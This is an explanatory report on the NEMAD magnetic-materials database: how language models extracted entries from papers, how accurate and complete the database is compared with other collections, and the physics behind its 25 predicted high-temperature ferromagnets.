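# The Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD) and its 25 predicted high-temperature magnets

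## What is NEMAD, and what was announced?

The Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD) is a public, searchable collection of data on magnetic materials. Three researchers at the University of New Hampshire built it by using large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to extract data from scientific papers. The data include each material's reported chemical composition, crystal structure and magnetic properties, such as the temperature at which it loses its magnetic order. Each entry gives a composition and the properties that one source reports for it, so several entries can describe the same compound.

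The team also produced prediction models and a list of candidate magnets, both of which press coverage has tended to confuse with the database. The models, trained on the database's entries, take a chemical formula and estimate whether the compound is magnetic, what kind of magnetic order it has, and up to what temperature that order lasts. The team then ran the models on compounds from the Materials Project, a separate public database of crystal structures with properties calculated from quantum mechanics. The published version of the candidate list has 25 compounds that the models predict will stay ferromagnetic above 500 K (227 °C).

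Each entry in NEMAD is based on a laboratory measurement reported in a paper. The 25 candidates are predictions, and the researchers measured none of them in the study. An entry is wrong if the language model misread the paper or the paper itself was wrong, but a candidate can be wrong even if every entry in the database is correct.

### From preprint to press coverage

In September 2024, Itani, Zhang and Zang posted a preprint, *Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD)*, describing a database of 26,706 magnetic materials. They listed 62 ferromagnetic candidates with predicted transition temperatures above 500 K and 19 antiferromagnetic candidates with predicted transition temperatures above 100 K. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in Nature Communications in 2025 (volume 16, article 9415). By then the database had grown to 67,573 entries and the list of ferromagnetic candidates had shrunk to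 25.

Some of the growth may come from looser entry criteria. In the preprint's version, a composition needed at least one transition temperature. *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* (Mahata and Priefer, 2026) describes a later release that required only one magnetic property of any kind and drew on historical sources as well as journal articles. *Indirect prediction and screening of frustrated magnetic materials using machine learning* (Burganova, Piyanzina and colleagues, 2026) gives yet another size, with more than 33,000 records and 19 features per record, compared with 15 features in the preprint. Figures for NEMAD are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version they describe.

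The university announced the work on 3 November 2025 in *UNH Researchers Harness AI to Discover Magnetic Materials* (Potier, 2025), which described a database of 67,573 entries "including 25 previously unrecognized compounds that remain magnetic even at high temperatures". This wording places the 25 compounds in the database and presents their predicted magnetism as observed. According to the preprint, Itani and colleagues removed every material already in NEMAD before screening the Materials Project, so the candidates were not among NEMAD's entries. ScienceDaily reposted the announcement on 19 February 2026, and many outlets then dated the research to that month, although it was already several months old. The research was published in Nature Communications, not Nature.

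Suman Itani, the lead author, is a doctoral student in physics. Yibo Zhang is a postdoctoral researcher in physics and chemistry, and Jiadong Zang is a professor of physics and Itani's advisor. According to the preprint's statement of contributions, Zang conceived the project, Itani and Zhang built the database, Itani developed the prediction models and Zhang made the website. The US Department of Energy's Office of Basic Energy Sciences funded the work under award DE-SC0020221. Itani told Potier that such research could reduce dependence on rare-earth elements and lower the cost of electric vehicles, benefits the team hopes for but has not demonstrated.

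This account is based on the preprint's full text and the later version's abstract, not the full text of the journal article. The methods and error figures therefore apply to the smaller 2024 database, except where the later version is named.

### Magnetic terms, with iron as the example

Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet. Its strength and direction are called its magnetic moment, which is measured in Bohr magnetons. One Bohr magneton is roughly the moment of a single electron's spin. In *Ab-initio calculation of magnetic exchange interactions using the spin-spiral method in VASP* (2025), Daglum, Stamenova and colleagues calculated a moment of 2.25 Bohr magnetons for an atom in an iron crystal, 1.61 in cobalt and 0.60 in nickel.

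Neighbouring moments affect one another through the exchange interaction, a quantum effect that makes the energy of two atoms depend on the angle between their moments. The usual description is the Heisenberg model, which gives the energy of the whole crystal as

H = −Σ J_ij S_i · S_j

Here S_i is an arrow of length one in the direction of moment i, J_ij is the strength of the coupling between atoms i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. If J_ij is positive, parallel arrows have the lowest energy. In iron, which is a ferromagnet, the coupling between nearest neighbours is positive and strong, about 21 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), so the moments line up and give the crystal a net magnetization.

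A negative J_ij favours moments that point in opposite directions. When equal moments alternate, they cancel, and the material is an antiferromagnet with no net magnetization. In lanthanum iron oxide (LaFeO₃), for example, neighbouring iron moments are coupled through the oxygen atoms between them and point in opposite directions. In a ferrimagnet, the opposing moments are unequal, so some magnetization remains. Magnetite, another iron oxide, is the oldest known example.

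Heat disrupts all of this magnetic order. A ferromagnet loses its order above its Curie temperature, which is 1043 K (770 °C) for iron. The atoms keep their magnetic moments, but the moments no longer align over long distances. The corresponding limit for an antiferromagnet is the Néel temperature. *Quantum benchmarks for magnetic energies and transition temperatures* (Alaei, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) lists measured values of 738 K for LaFeO₃ and 78 K for iron fluoride, FeF₂. Iron is the magnetic element in all three materials, yet their transition temperatures differ by a factor of more than ten, so predictions have to account for what surrounds the iron.

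Ferrimagnets also have a Curie temperature. The preprint sorts NEMAD's materials by the kind of temperature on record, so it would count a ferrimagnet with a reported Curie temperature as a ferromagnet.

Magnetization is the net magnetic moment per unit of volume. An iron crystal is made of repeating cubes with sides of 2.87 ångströms and two atoms per cube, so fully aligned iron would have a magnetization of about 1.8 million amperes per metre. An ordinary nail has almost no magnetization because its iron is divided into domains, small regions whose moments are aligned within each region but point in different directions from one region to another. Holding a strong magnet against the nail aligns the domains. The magnetization left after the magnet is removed is the remanence, and the reverse field needed to bring it to zero is the coercivity. Iron has a low coercivity, which is why the nail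 soon stops attracting paper clips. A permanent magnet needs a high coercivity, which a material can lack even if it has a high Curie temperature, as iron does.

Iron's main weakness as a permanent magnet is its low magnetic anisotropy, the energy needed to turn the magnetization away from a crystal's preferred direction. *Micromagnetics of rare-earth efficient permanent magnets* (2019) gives a demanding rule of thumb that, in a magnet with defects, the anisotropy constant K should exceed μ₀M², where M is the magnetization and μ₀ is the magnetic constant. For iron, μ₀M² is about 3.9 million joules per cubic metre, which is about eighty times the K of its cubic crystal.

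Anisotropy and full magnetization are properties of the crystal, but coercivity and remanence also depend on how the sample was made, so a chemical formula alone cannot determine them. *Permanent Magnets Based on Hard Ferrite Ceramics* (2023) lists crystallite size and structural defects among the causes, since both affect how domains form and grow. Mahata and Priefer found that among NEMAD entries with the same composition, the highest coercivity was typically about four times the lowest, though they say extraction errors may account for part of the spread.

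The strongest permanent magnets get their anisotropy from rare-earth elements, which are scandium, yttrium and the fifteen lanthanides from lanthanum to lutetium. Most of the lanthanides have a partly filled inner shell of electrons, called 4f, which gives the atom a magnetic moment. The spin of these electrons couples strongly to their motion around the nucleus, which ties the direction of the moment to the shape of the electron cloud and so to the surrounding crystal. *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014) attributes the high coercivity of rare-earth magnets to their very high anisotropy. In neodymium-iron-boron magnets, iron provides most of the magnetization and neodymium provides most of the anisotropy. Manufacturers add dysprosium, another rare earth, to raise the anisotropy further, but this reduces the magnetization because dysprosium's moments point against those of iron.

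### Why transition temperatures are hard to calculate

Quantum mechanics determines a material's Curie temperature, so in principle researchers could calculate it without a database of measurements. The standard tool is density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a crystal's energy from the density of its electrons instead of following every electron separately. The Materials Project consists largely of such calculations. DFT is exact in theory, but one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation term, has no known usable formula. Researchers have to choose among approximations to it, and the results for magnetism are sensitive to that choice.

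A transition temperature also takes more than one calculation. Researchers first compute the crystal's energy with its moments in various arrangements and derive the couplings J_ij from the differences. They then need a statistical theory to find the temperature at which heat overcomes the couplings. The simplest, the mean-field approximation, treats each atom as if it felt only the average of the others:

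k_B T_C = (2/3) Σ J_0j

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and the sum adds up the couplings between one atom and all the rest. An iron atom has eight nearest neighbours at about 21 meV and six slightly farther away at about 5 meV. These alone would give a Curie temperature of roughly 1,530 K. The couplings to more distant atoms are small and vary in sign, but there are many of them, and with all of them in the sum Daglum and colleagues arrived at 1194 K. They then put the same couplings into the random-phase approximation, a better theory that includes collective waves of the moments, and got 820 K. The measured value of 1043 K lies between the two. For cobalt the better theory gave 1383 K against a measured 1388 K, which is superb, but for nickel it gave 530 K against 627 K.

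The calculation sometimes works very well, but it is hard to know in advance when it will, and a good match can be an accident. *Beyond the random phase approximation for calculating Curie temperatures in ferromagnets* (2024) describes a close agreement with experiment that resulted from two offsetting errors. The couplings were too weak, and the mean-field step then overestimated the Curie temperature.

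Alaei and colleagues separated the two sources of error. For the electronic error, they computed the energy difference between parallel and antiparallel moments in the iron oxide Fe₂O₃ and four other antiferromagnets. Four versions of DFT gave 171, 339, 393 and 507 meV per magnetic atom for Fe₂O₃, compared with a reference value of 239.5 meV that they reconstructed from neutron-scattering experiments. For the statistical error, they used couplings from neutron experiments on 17 compounds and compared simulations that treat the moments as classical arrows with simulations that treat them as quantum objects. A simple correction factor reduced the average difference in transition temperature from 81.7 K to 8.2 K, so the statistical error looks largely correctable, at least in the models they tested. The electronic error is harder to remove because no version of DFT came closest to the reference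 value for every compound.

The usual method is also hard to apply to thousands of compounds, because people must decide for each one which magnetic arrangement to start from, how many shells of neighbours to include, and so on. Brännvall, Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Curie temperature of magnetic materials with automated calculations*, avoided the individual couplings by comparing the energy of the ordered state with that of a disordered one. Even with the constants in their formula fitted to measured values, their best model was off by about 126 K on average over 32 magnets. An error that large would put many compounds near a 500 K threshold on the wrong side of it.

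Calculations can get even the type of magnetic order wrong. Brännvall and colleagues cite an automated search that was tested on materials known not to be ferromagnetic. It correctly ruled out ferromagnetism in 95% of cases but found the experimental arrangement in 60%. Schoener, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A New Workflow for Materials Discovery* that the Materials Project warns users in its documentation not to treat its calculated magnetic order as a prediction of the true ground state. This matters for the candidates because, in the preprint, Itani and colleagues kept a compound only if their classification model and the Materials Project's calculated label agreed on its magnetic type.

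For the temperatures themselves, they relied on measurements. They argued that DFT handles the strongly interacting electrons of magnetic materials poorly, requires the crystal structure in advance, and takes too much computation for crystals with large repeating units. A model that learns from measured temperatures avoids these problems and can make predictions from a chemical formula alone. But it needs enough reliable measurements of similar compounds, and in 2024 those were scattered across tens of thousands of papers.

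## How did language models turn papers into database entries?

To collect those measurements, NEMAD's developers searched for papers, downloaded them, converted them to plain text, and had a language model fill in a fixed set of fields for each material. The last step is the hardest because a paper may give a compound's formula on one page and its Curie temperature on another, and the model has to match them correctly.

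### From keyword search to plain text

For the 2024 version, Itani and colleagues used a web-scraping tool to search journal websites for the keywords "Ferromagnetic", "Anti-ferromagnetic", "Curie" and "Néel". This gave them about 40,000 digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles. On a conference poster about the same 26,706 materials, they reported more than 50,000 DOIs and did not explain the difference.

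The articles came from one publisher, Elsevier, which may have affected the mix of materials. Only about a third of the entries are antiferromagnets. Itani and colleagues suggest this is partly because many studies of antiferromagnetic oxides appear in other publishers' journals, such as those of the American Physical Society.

The team downloaded the articles through an application programming interface (API), a service that lets a program with an access key request full texts by DOI. Most articles arrived as XML files, in which tags mark each title, paragraph and table cell. The team's parser removed the tags and saved each article's DOI, title, abstract and body in separate columns of a plain-text table. *Large Language Model-Driven Database for Thermoelectric Materials* (Itani, Zhang and Zang, 2025) describes the same procedure for a sister database of 7,123 compounds that convert heat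 into electricity. The aim there was to keep only what a reader would see in an article's PDF.

The parser also converted tables, which is important because papers on a series of related compounds often list their properties in tables. The preprint describes no step for reading graphs, so the workflow would probably miss a Curie temperature that appears only in a plotted curve.

### Earlier methods worked sentence by sentence

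Other groups had already extracted transition temperatures automatically. Court and Cole (2018), in *Auto-generated materials database of Curie and Néel temperatures via semi-supervised relationship extraction*, built their collection with ChemDataExtractor, a text-mining toolkit that combines a trained model that recognizes chemical names with hand-written rules for phrases and tables. A rule might look for a compound name followed by "has a Curie temperature of", a number and a unit. Such rules fail when a sentence differs even slightly from the expected wording, and each new property needs new rules.

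To catch more of the variation, Court and Cole added a modified version of Snowball, an algorithm that learns wordings from examples. They went through 400 articles by hand and collected 870 known facts, each made up of a compound, a type of temperature, a number and a unit. The program found the sentences that contained these facts, grouped similar sentences and reduced each group to a pattern with gaps for the four parts. Each pattern P got a confidence score C(P), the share of its matches in the training sentences that were correct. When a new sentence resembles one or more patterns, the confidence in the extracted fact r is

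C(r) = 1 − Π [1 − C(P_i) × s_i]

where s_i is the similarity between the sentence and pattern i, from 0 to 1, and Π multiplies the terms for all matching patterns. Suppose a sentence matches one pattern that has a confidence of 0.8, with a similarity of 0.9. The result is 0.72, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the program rejects the fact. If the sentence also matches a pattern with a confidence of 0.7, again with a similarity of 0.9, the result rises to 1 − 0.28 × 0.37, or about 0.90, and the program accepts it. In practice Snowball contributed only 1,350 of the 39,822 records, and the hand-written rules produced the rest.

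Gilligan, Cobelli and colleagues (2023), in *A rule-free workflow for the automated generation of databases from scientific literature*, replaced the rules with BERT, a language model that they trained to label text rather than write it. They trained a separate version for each of three tasks. The first picks out sentences that probably report a Curie temperature, the second marks the compounds and temperatures in them, and the third matches each temperature to its compound. If a sentence gives the Curie temperatures of iron and cobalt as 1043 K and 1394 K "respectively", the third version has to classify four possible pairs, two of which are correct. This matching was the least reliable of the three tasks. The workflow extracted 3,518 entries from the running text of about 180,000 papers, without using their tables.

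Because BERT only labels words that are already in the text, it cannot make up a temperature. This was one reason Gilligan and colleagues preferred it to generative models such as GPT, which sometimes produce false values that nobody could find by hand in a large database. But BERT also cannot write out a formula that a paper only implies.

Working one sentence at a time also loses context. Gilligan and colleagues point out that barium titanate's "Curie temperature" of 120 °C refers to its electrical polarization, not magnetism, but the sentence reporting it can look just like one about a magnet. Court and Cole had similar trouble with the symbol T_c, which also stands for the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. Their toolkit did search earlier paragraphs for a missing compound name, but they found it very hard to make this work across different writing styles.

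### GPTArticleExtractor

The New Hampshire group took a different approach, using instructions in plain English in place of rules or labelled training sentences. Zhang, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *GPTArticleExtractor*, tested the method on 22,120 articles that the *Journal of Magnetism and Magnetic Materials* published between 2000 and 2023. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 for most of the work and the more capable GPT-4 for the final summary. For each article, the workflow ran as follows:

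1. GPT-3.5 received the title and abstract and answered "True" or "False" to the question of whether the article was a research study about materials. Only articles with a "True" went further.
2. The program cut the text into chunks of 500 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 500 of them make up roughly 350 words of ordinary prose.
3. It converted each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the chunk's content. Passages about similar things have vectors that lie close together.
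4. It did the same with questions about the article's compounds, transition temperatures, crystal structure and space group (the symmetry of the crystal). For each question, a software library called FAISS (Facebook AI Similarity Search) found the five closest chunks.
5. GPT-3.5 answered each question from its five chunks.
6. GPT-4 received the title, the abstract and these answers, and combined them into a record in JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value.

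In step 4, "closest" can mean the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. If q is the vector for the question and c the vector for a chunk, the distance is

d(q, c) = √[Σ (q_k − c_k)²]

where k runs over the numbers in the lists. A small distance means that a chunk is about the right subject, which does not guarantee that it contains the answer. A general discussion of Curie temperatures could rank above the one sentence that reports the measured value.

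The procedure was this elaborate because the models could accept only a limited length of text and GPT-4 was expensive. GPT-4 cost $0.06 per thousand tokens, thirty times as much as GPT-3.5. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per article, sending all 22,120 articles to GPT-4 in full would have cost about $13,000.

The workflow flagged 4,639 articles as reports on magnetic materials, and the team then compared every resulting entry with its source. Of these entries, 44.5% had both a transition temperature and structural information. The team set aside the 20.4% that had only the temperature and the 15.5% that had only the structure. A further 2.8% came from purely theoretical papers, and 16.8% were irrelevant. The final database had 2,035 entries. Zhang and colleagues give the accuracy as 83.2%, but they counted every entry except the irrelevant ones as accurate, including the incomplete and theoretical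 entries they left out of the database.

They also looked for papers that the workflow had missed. Of 100 randomly chosen articles that it had not flagged, 13 met the criteria for inclusion. They estimated that the database was missing about 2,000 eligible articles, roughly as many as it contained. Some relevant sentences were long and complicated, and the 500-token limit could cut them in two. In other articles, the temperatures were in tables or images, which the models could not interpret in this version of the workflow.

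### Sending nearly the whole article

When Itani and colleagues applied the method to NEMAD, they at first kept the way it selected chunks but changed the prompts. They added coercivity, magnetization and other magnetic properties to the list of fields. They also included one example of the desired output (one-shot prompting) so that every answer would have the same format.

This version still missed materials in papers that covered several compounds. Each question came with at most 2,500 tokens of text, so if a paper described eight compounds in eight places, some could easily fall outside the selection. The original prompt for GPT-4's final summary may have made this worse, since its instruction to "identify the material being studied in this article" used the singular.

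Variable compositions caused further losses. Researchers often write one general formula for a whole series, such as La₁₋ₓSrₓMnO₃, and state the values of x separately. The model then has to find those values and calculate the actual proportions. Itani and colleagues addressed this by asking for an exact composition in the prompt and telling the model to "include any value of the variable mentioned". But this could not help if the values of x were in a chunk that the model never received.

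They solved that problem with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. It received the entire article except the introduction and references, instead of five chunks per question. It returned a list with a separate record for each composition, including all the properties the paper gave for it.

Itani and colleagues do not explain why they left out the introduction. Introductions often quote other groups' measurements, so leaving them out may have kept the model from attributing those measurements to the wrong paper. It could also have left the model without some compounds' formulas, because Court and Cole report that some papers give a compound's full formula in the introduction, label it "(1)", and use only the label from then on.

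According to the preprint, the new workflow gave more comprehensive, precise and organized results. This is plausible, but the preprint contains no side-by-side test of the two workflows and no breakdown of how many of the 26,706 entries came from each.

Each record had fifteen fields:

- the chemical composition
- the Curie, Néel and Curie–Weiss temperatures (the last is a measure of the overall strength and sign of the magnetic interactions)
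- the crystal structure, lattice structure, lattice parameters and space group
- the coercivity, magnetization, magnetic moment, remanence and susceptibility
- the DOI of the source and whether the article was experimental

Many fields are empty because few papers report all of these properties. The 2024 database required one transition temperature per entry, a looser rule than in the trial, which also required structural information.

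NEMAD's fields do not include atomic positions, so an entry does not fully define a crystal. Schoener and colleagues therefore had to match entries with structures from another database before they could train models that need those positions. The composition field holds free text, and Burganova and colleagues found that many entries included comments on synthesis conditions, particle size, isotopes or the form of the sample. They had to remove these comments before a program could process the formulas.

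### An invented example

The following passage is invented, including its numbers. Suppose a paper's methods section contains this sentence:

> We prepared La₁₋ₓSrₓMnO₃ ceramics with x = 0.2 and x = 0.3 and measured their magnetization at 300 K.

Several pages later, the results section continues:

> The Curie temperature rises from 305 K to 365 K with increasing strontium content. The sample with more strontium has a coercivity of 15 Oe.

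(Oe stands for oersted, a unit of magnetic field.) For x = 0.2, the proportion of lanthanum is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and for x = 0.3 it is 0.7. The passage should therefore yield two entries:

| Composition | Curie temperature | Coercivity |
|---|---|---|
| La₀.₈Sr₀.₂MnO₃ | 305 K | not reported |
| La₀.₇Sr₀.₃MnO₃ | 365 K | 15 Oe |

Neither formula appears in the text, and the sentence with the temperatures doesn't mention a compound. The BERT workflow would discard that sentence because it keeps only sentences that mention both a compound and a temperature. ChemDataExtractor might find the general formula in an earlier paragraph, but it would still have to match each value of x to its temperature. Court and Cole wrote extra rules for such formulas because the standard toolkit either missed the compound or failed to connect it with the temperature.

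GPTArticleExtractor could retrieve the right chunk for each question, the one about compounds and the one about temperatures. But GPT-4 would receive two separate summaries, one with the general formula and the values of x, the other with the two temperatures. If the second summary left out the words "with increasing strontium content", nothing would indicate the order of the temperatures, and GPT-4 could swap them. It could also return a single record with a Curie temperature of "305–365 K". Itani and colleagues replaced temperature ranges with their midpoint when they prepared the data for their prediction models. Here the midpoint would be 335 K, which is wrong for both compounds.

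GPT-4o would receive both sections in full, so it would be less likely to miss a compound or mix up the order. It could still assign the coercivity to both samples or record the measurement temperature of 300 K as a Curie temperature. Gilligan and colleagues suspected that some Curie temperatures in their own data were also measurement temperatures, because the data had a peak near room temperature that was absent from a hand-compiled collection.

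A generative model could also add something that is not in the paper, such as an entry for x = 0.25. Compounds of this family are well studied, so its training data may well have included typical Curie temperatures for them. An invented value could then look reasonable, and only a comparison with the paper would expose it.

One safeguard is to have people make the final entries. *Development of LLM-assisted data curation tools for the Starrydata materials science database* (2025) presents a tool that turns a paper's PDF into a structured summary for curators to consult as they enter the data. The New Hampshire team had checked every entry in its trial, but checked a random sample of 200 for the much larger NEMAD.

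### From 26,706 to 67,573 entries

The trial and the two versions of NEMAD compare as follows:

| Collection | Sources | Required besides a composition | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTArticleExtractor trial | 22,120 articles from one journal | a transition temperature and structural information | 2,035 |
| NEMAD, 2024 preprint | about 40,000 article identifiers | a transition temperature | 26,706 |
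| NEMAD, later release | articles and historical sources, number unknown | any magnetic property or transition temperature | 67,573 |

The trial produced about 9 entries per 100 articles, compared with about 67 in the preprint, or about 53 if the poster's count of identifiers is correct. Several changes could have contributed to this increase. The team searched by keyword instead of taking a whole journal, included tables, and no longer required structural information, and GPT-4o could return many entries for one paper.

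The wider rule that Mahata and Priefer describe could have added many entries even without new papers. For example, a study of magnetic nanoparticles may report their magnetization and coercivity at room temperature without measuring their Curie temperature. The later rule includes such materials, which the 2024 rule excluded.

Mahata and Priefer do not name the historical sources, but older literature could add many compounds that recent articles do not cover. Gilligan and colleagues compared their 3,518 entries, drawn largely from recent papers, with a hand-compiled collection of 3,638 ferromagnets that included results from as early as the 1950s, and found only 687 compounds in common. Itani and colleagues had already noted in the preprint that some magnetic data were scattered across books and hard to access electronically.

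Zhang and colleagues left out articles from before 2000, however, because many exist only as PDFs, which are harder to process. They suggested using optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of pages into text, to include them. The team may later have done something similar, since Potier reports in the university's announcement that Zang thinks the language model behind the project could also help modernize library holdings by converting images into text.

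Converting images to text can also introduce errors. In *Constructing Superconductivity and Magnetism Databases using Large Language Models*, Primeau, Zhang and Del Maestro list correcting OCR text among the problems they faced in a similar project. Chemical formulas are especially vulnerable, since one misread subscript makes the formula describe a different compound.

It is unclear from the preprint, the later abstract and the university's announcement how many of the 40,867 additional entries came from the wider rule and how many from new sources. It is also unclear whether the team added other publishers' journals, as it had planned, or reprocessed the original articles with a newer model. The number that came from the wider rule matters for the predictions because an entry that gives only a coercivity or a magnetization cannot help train a model that predicts Curie temperatures, though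 it makes the database more useful for other purposes.

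## What does the database contain, and how accurate is it?

Most published statistics on NEMAD's contents describe the 2024 version, which has 26,706 entries covering 84 chemical elements. About 35% of the materials are antiferromagnets, and most of the others are ferromagnets.

To train their prediction models, Itani and colleagues reduced the ferromagnetic entries to 11,923 compounds with different compositions. About 51% of these have a Curie temperature below 300 K (roughly room temperature), and 22% have one above 600 K. A model therefore has only about 2,600 examples from which to learn what keeps a material ferromagnetic at high temperatures.

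Ajaib, Nasir and Rehman (2025), in *Explainable AI for Curie Temperature Prediction in Magnetic Materials*, cleaned the same version of the database and used a clustering algorithm to sort the compounds with Curie temperatures into four rough groups by composition. The largest group has 4,826 compounds, mostly oxides rich in manganese, lanthanum and strontium. Another 4,744 are mainly compounds of iron, cobalt and rare earths, 2,730 are metallic compounds of manganese and nickel, and 760 are rich in carbon or phosphorus. More than a third of the "ferromagnets" are thus oxides, whose magnetism works quite differently from that of the metals used in strong permanent magnets.

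Rare earths are common among the antiferromagnets too. Burganova and colleagues used a larger version of the database and kept about 3,950 compounds with Néel temperatures. They report that about 61% of these contain a rare-earth element and 40% contain oxygen.

Many entries have empty fields, which limits what researchers can do with the data. In the preprint's version of the database, only 5,176 ferromagnetic entries had both a crystal system and a space group, the two structural features that Itani and colleagues wanted for one of their models. Coercivity values are even scarcer. Mahata and Priefer found only 1,736 records with both the Curie temperature and the coercivity they needed.

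NEMAD also has little detail on magnetic order. Sun and Peng (2026) point out in *MagTrace* that its entries give at most the kind of order, such as antiferromagnetic. A full description would include the propagation vector, which specifies how the pattern of magnetic moments repeats from one unit cell to the next. Without it, two antiferromagnets with quite different patterns can look the same in NEMAD.

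### Why are there so many ferromagnets?

Itani and colleagues attribute the surplus of ferromagnets to alloys as well as to their reliance on Elsevier journals. Researchers can mix metals in many proportions, each proportion counts as a new composition, and mixtures that contain iron are likely to be ferromagnetic.

Other collections only weakly support the idea that the choice of publisher explains the shortage of antiferromagnets. The group's own trial, which used a single Elsevier journal, yielded 76% ferromagnets. But Court and Cole also used other publishers, and 72% of their records were Curie temperatures. Kelly and Cole (2025), in *A dataset of Curie and Néel temperatures auto-generated with ChemDataExtractor*, used papers from Elsevier and the Royal Society of Chemistry and got 74%. Some of these records are not about ferromagnets, since both groups' programs could mistake other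 critical temperatures for Curie temperatures. The comparison cannot rule out the publisher explanation, because none of the collections used the journals of the American Physical Society, where Itani and colleagues expect to find many of the missing antiferromagnets.

MAGNDATA, the main hand-curated collection of measured magnetic structures, has the opposite imbalance and consists mostly of antiferromagnets, according to Schoener and colleagues. The proportions in these databases probably depend more on how people gathered the data than on how common each kind of magnet is.

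### Entries, compositions and materials

NEMAD contains 67,573 entries, a figure that is easily mistaken for the number of materials. Even Sun and Peng write that the database "lists 67,573 magnetic materials".

The preprint's figures allow a rough estimate of the number of distinct compositions. To train a classification model, Itani and colleagues combined their database with 11,389 non-magnetic compounds, which gave 28,168 unique entries. The magnetic part must therefore have had about 16,800 distinct compositions, or one for every 1.6 entries, although some entries may have been dropped because their formulas were unusable rather than because they were repeats. At the same ratio, the later version would have about 42,000 compositions. The true number could be lower, because the newly included measurements of coercivity and magnetization may often be of well-known materials.

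Duplicate entries arise because several groups measure the same compound, and they do not always write its formula the same way. *Predicting the Curie Temperature of Magnetic Materials with Machine Learning* (2025) gives the examples Ni₀.₈₃Co₀.₁₇ and Ni₈₃Co₁₇, which are the same alloy, and Gd₉₅Ga₅, which simplifies to Gd₁₉Ga. A program can recognize such pairs by converting each formula into each element's share of the atoms. For Fe₃Sn₂, the shares are 3/5 iron and 2/5 tin.

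The same composition can also describe more than one material. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, and many magnetic compounds have several crystal structures with different magnetic properties. Schoener and colleagues faced this problem when they matched NEMAD to the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a collection of measured structures. Matching by formula alone gave 11,292 records with Néel temperatures and 8,213 with Curie temperatures. When they also required the space group to match, these numbers fell to 5,147 and 3,821.

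Much of this loss may come from the many entries that lack a space group. But matching by formula had clearly paired some entries with the wrong crystals. Schoener and colleagues measured how much the unit cells matched to the same NEMAD entry differed from their average. This measure fell from 7.51 to 0.85 square ångströms when they required the space groups to agree.

The number of compositions may also overstate the database's variety. If a team replaces lanthanum with strontium in steps of 10%, each step counts as a new composition, though a chemist would call them all one family. Thousands of NEMAD's compositions could be variants like these.

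### How accurate are the entries?

Itani and colleagues compared 200 random records from the 2024 version with the original articles. They found a precision of 0.97, which corresponds to 194 correct records and 6 wrong ones.

Another random sample of 200 could easily have contained 3 errors or 10. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a measured share p in a sample of n, its limits are

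[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.97 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 0.94 to 0.99.

If the same precision held for all 67,573 entries in the later version, about 2,000 would be wrong, with a range of about 900 to 4,300 based on the interval. That is a good result for a database of this size, but nobody knows which entries are wrong.

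The figure may also not hold for the later release, because the sample came from the smaller version. The later release drew partly on historical sources, and some evidence suggests that language models have more trouble with older papers. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, manual checking eliminated a large share of the articles published before about 2012, which they took as a sign that the model understood recent papers better. If, for illustration, 10% of the 40,867 added entries were wrong, the database would have about 4,900 wrong entries in total and an overall precision of 0.93.

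The meaning of 0.97 also depends on whether it applies to whole records or single values. If a record counted as correct only when every field was correct, 0.97 is impressive, because a record can have many fields. If values were scored individually, a record with five values would be entirely correct only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵), assuming independent errors. The composition and the Curie temperature, which are all some users need, would both be correct more often than that.

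In either case, the check can show only whether an entry matches its article. If the article reports a wrong temperature because of a faulty thermometer or an impure sample, a language model can copy it accurately and the entry will still be wrong.

### How much is missing?

The preprint does not report NEMAD's recall, so the share of reported measurements that the workflow missed is unknown. The closest evidence comes from the trial, where 13 of 100 randomly chosen articles that the workflow had passed over should have been included. The workflow passed over 17,481 articles in total, so it missed an estimated 2,300 (Zhang and colleagues rounded this to 2,000). The trial database had 2,035 entries, which implies a recall of roughly 47%. Because the estimate is based on only 100 articles, recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 60%.

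NEMAD's recall is probably higher than the trial's, because its final workflow sends the language model almost the whole article, including the tables, whereas the trial sent a few short chunks. But there is no measurement to confirm this.

Recall in this sense also covers only the articles that a team downloaded, so a database with perfect recall can still lack most known magnets. Kelly and Cole compared their 18,819 unique compounds with the 17,097 that Court and Cole had collected seven years earlier, and only 3,740 appeared in both. Different spellings and wrong records must account for some of the mismatch, but neither collection can be close to complete.

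A compound missing from NEMAD may still have been measured, so a magnet that seems new may already be known.

### Comparison with other collections

The main alternatives differ widely in size and in how their makers checked them:

| Collection | Entries | Precision | Recall | Sample checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court and Cole, 2018 | 39,822 | 73% | 56% | 200 records for precision, 50 articles for recall |
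| Gilligan and colleagues, 2023 | 3,518 | 67% | 31% | 200 abstracts with 45 Curie temperatures |
| Kelly and Cole, 2025 | 56,037 | 72% | 61% | 230 articles |
| NEMAD, 2024 preprint | 26,706 | 97% | not reported | 200 records |
| MAGNDATA, October 2026 | 2,447 | no figure | no figure | people enter the data by hand |

Court and Cole's database is now mainly of historical interest. Kelly and Cole rebuilt it by running newer versions of the same tools, ChemDataExtractor and the Snowball algorithm, on 108,181 articles. The new Snowball is pretrained and takes minutes to set up, while the hand-written rules they also tested took weeks. The new database is larger than the old one and about as precise.

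Taken at face value, NEMAD's error rate is about a ninth of theirs. The figures are not strictly comparable, however, for several reasons.

Court and Cole counted a record as wrong if any field was wrong. So did Kelly and Cole, whose test covered the compound's name, the temperature and the unit. A NEMAD record has more fields, and a different rule for partly correct records could raise or lower its accuracy figure. The samples also differ. Kelly and Cole sampled articles rather than records, and kept only those that contained something to find or in which the program had made a mistake. Gilligan and colleagues tested their workflow on abstracts, which are much shorter than articles and usually have no tables.

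Some of the samples are also very small. Gilligan and colleagues' workflow found 14 of 45 temperatures (31% recall), and 14 of the 21 values it extracted were correct (67% precision). The 95% interval for that precision runs from about 45% to 83%. In every case, the people who built the database also assessed its accuracy.

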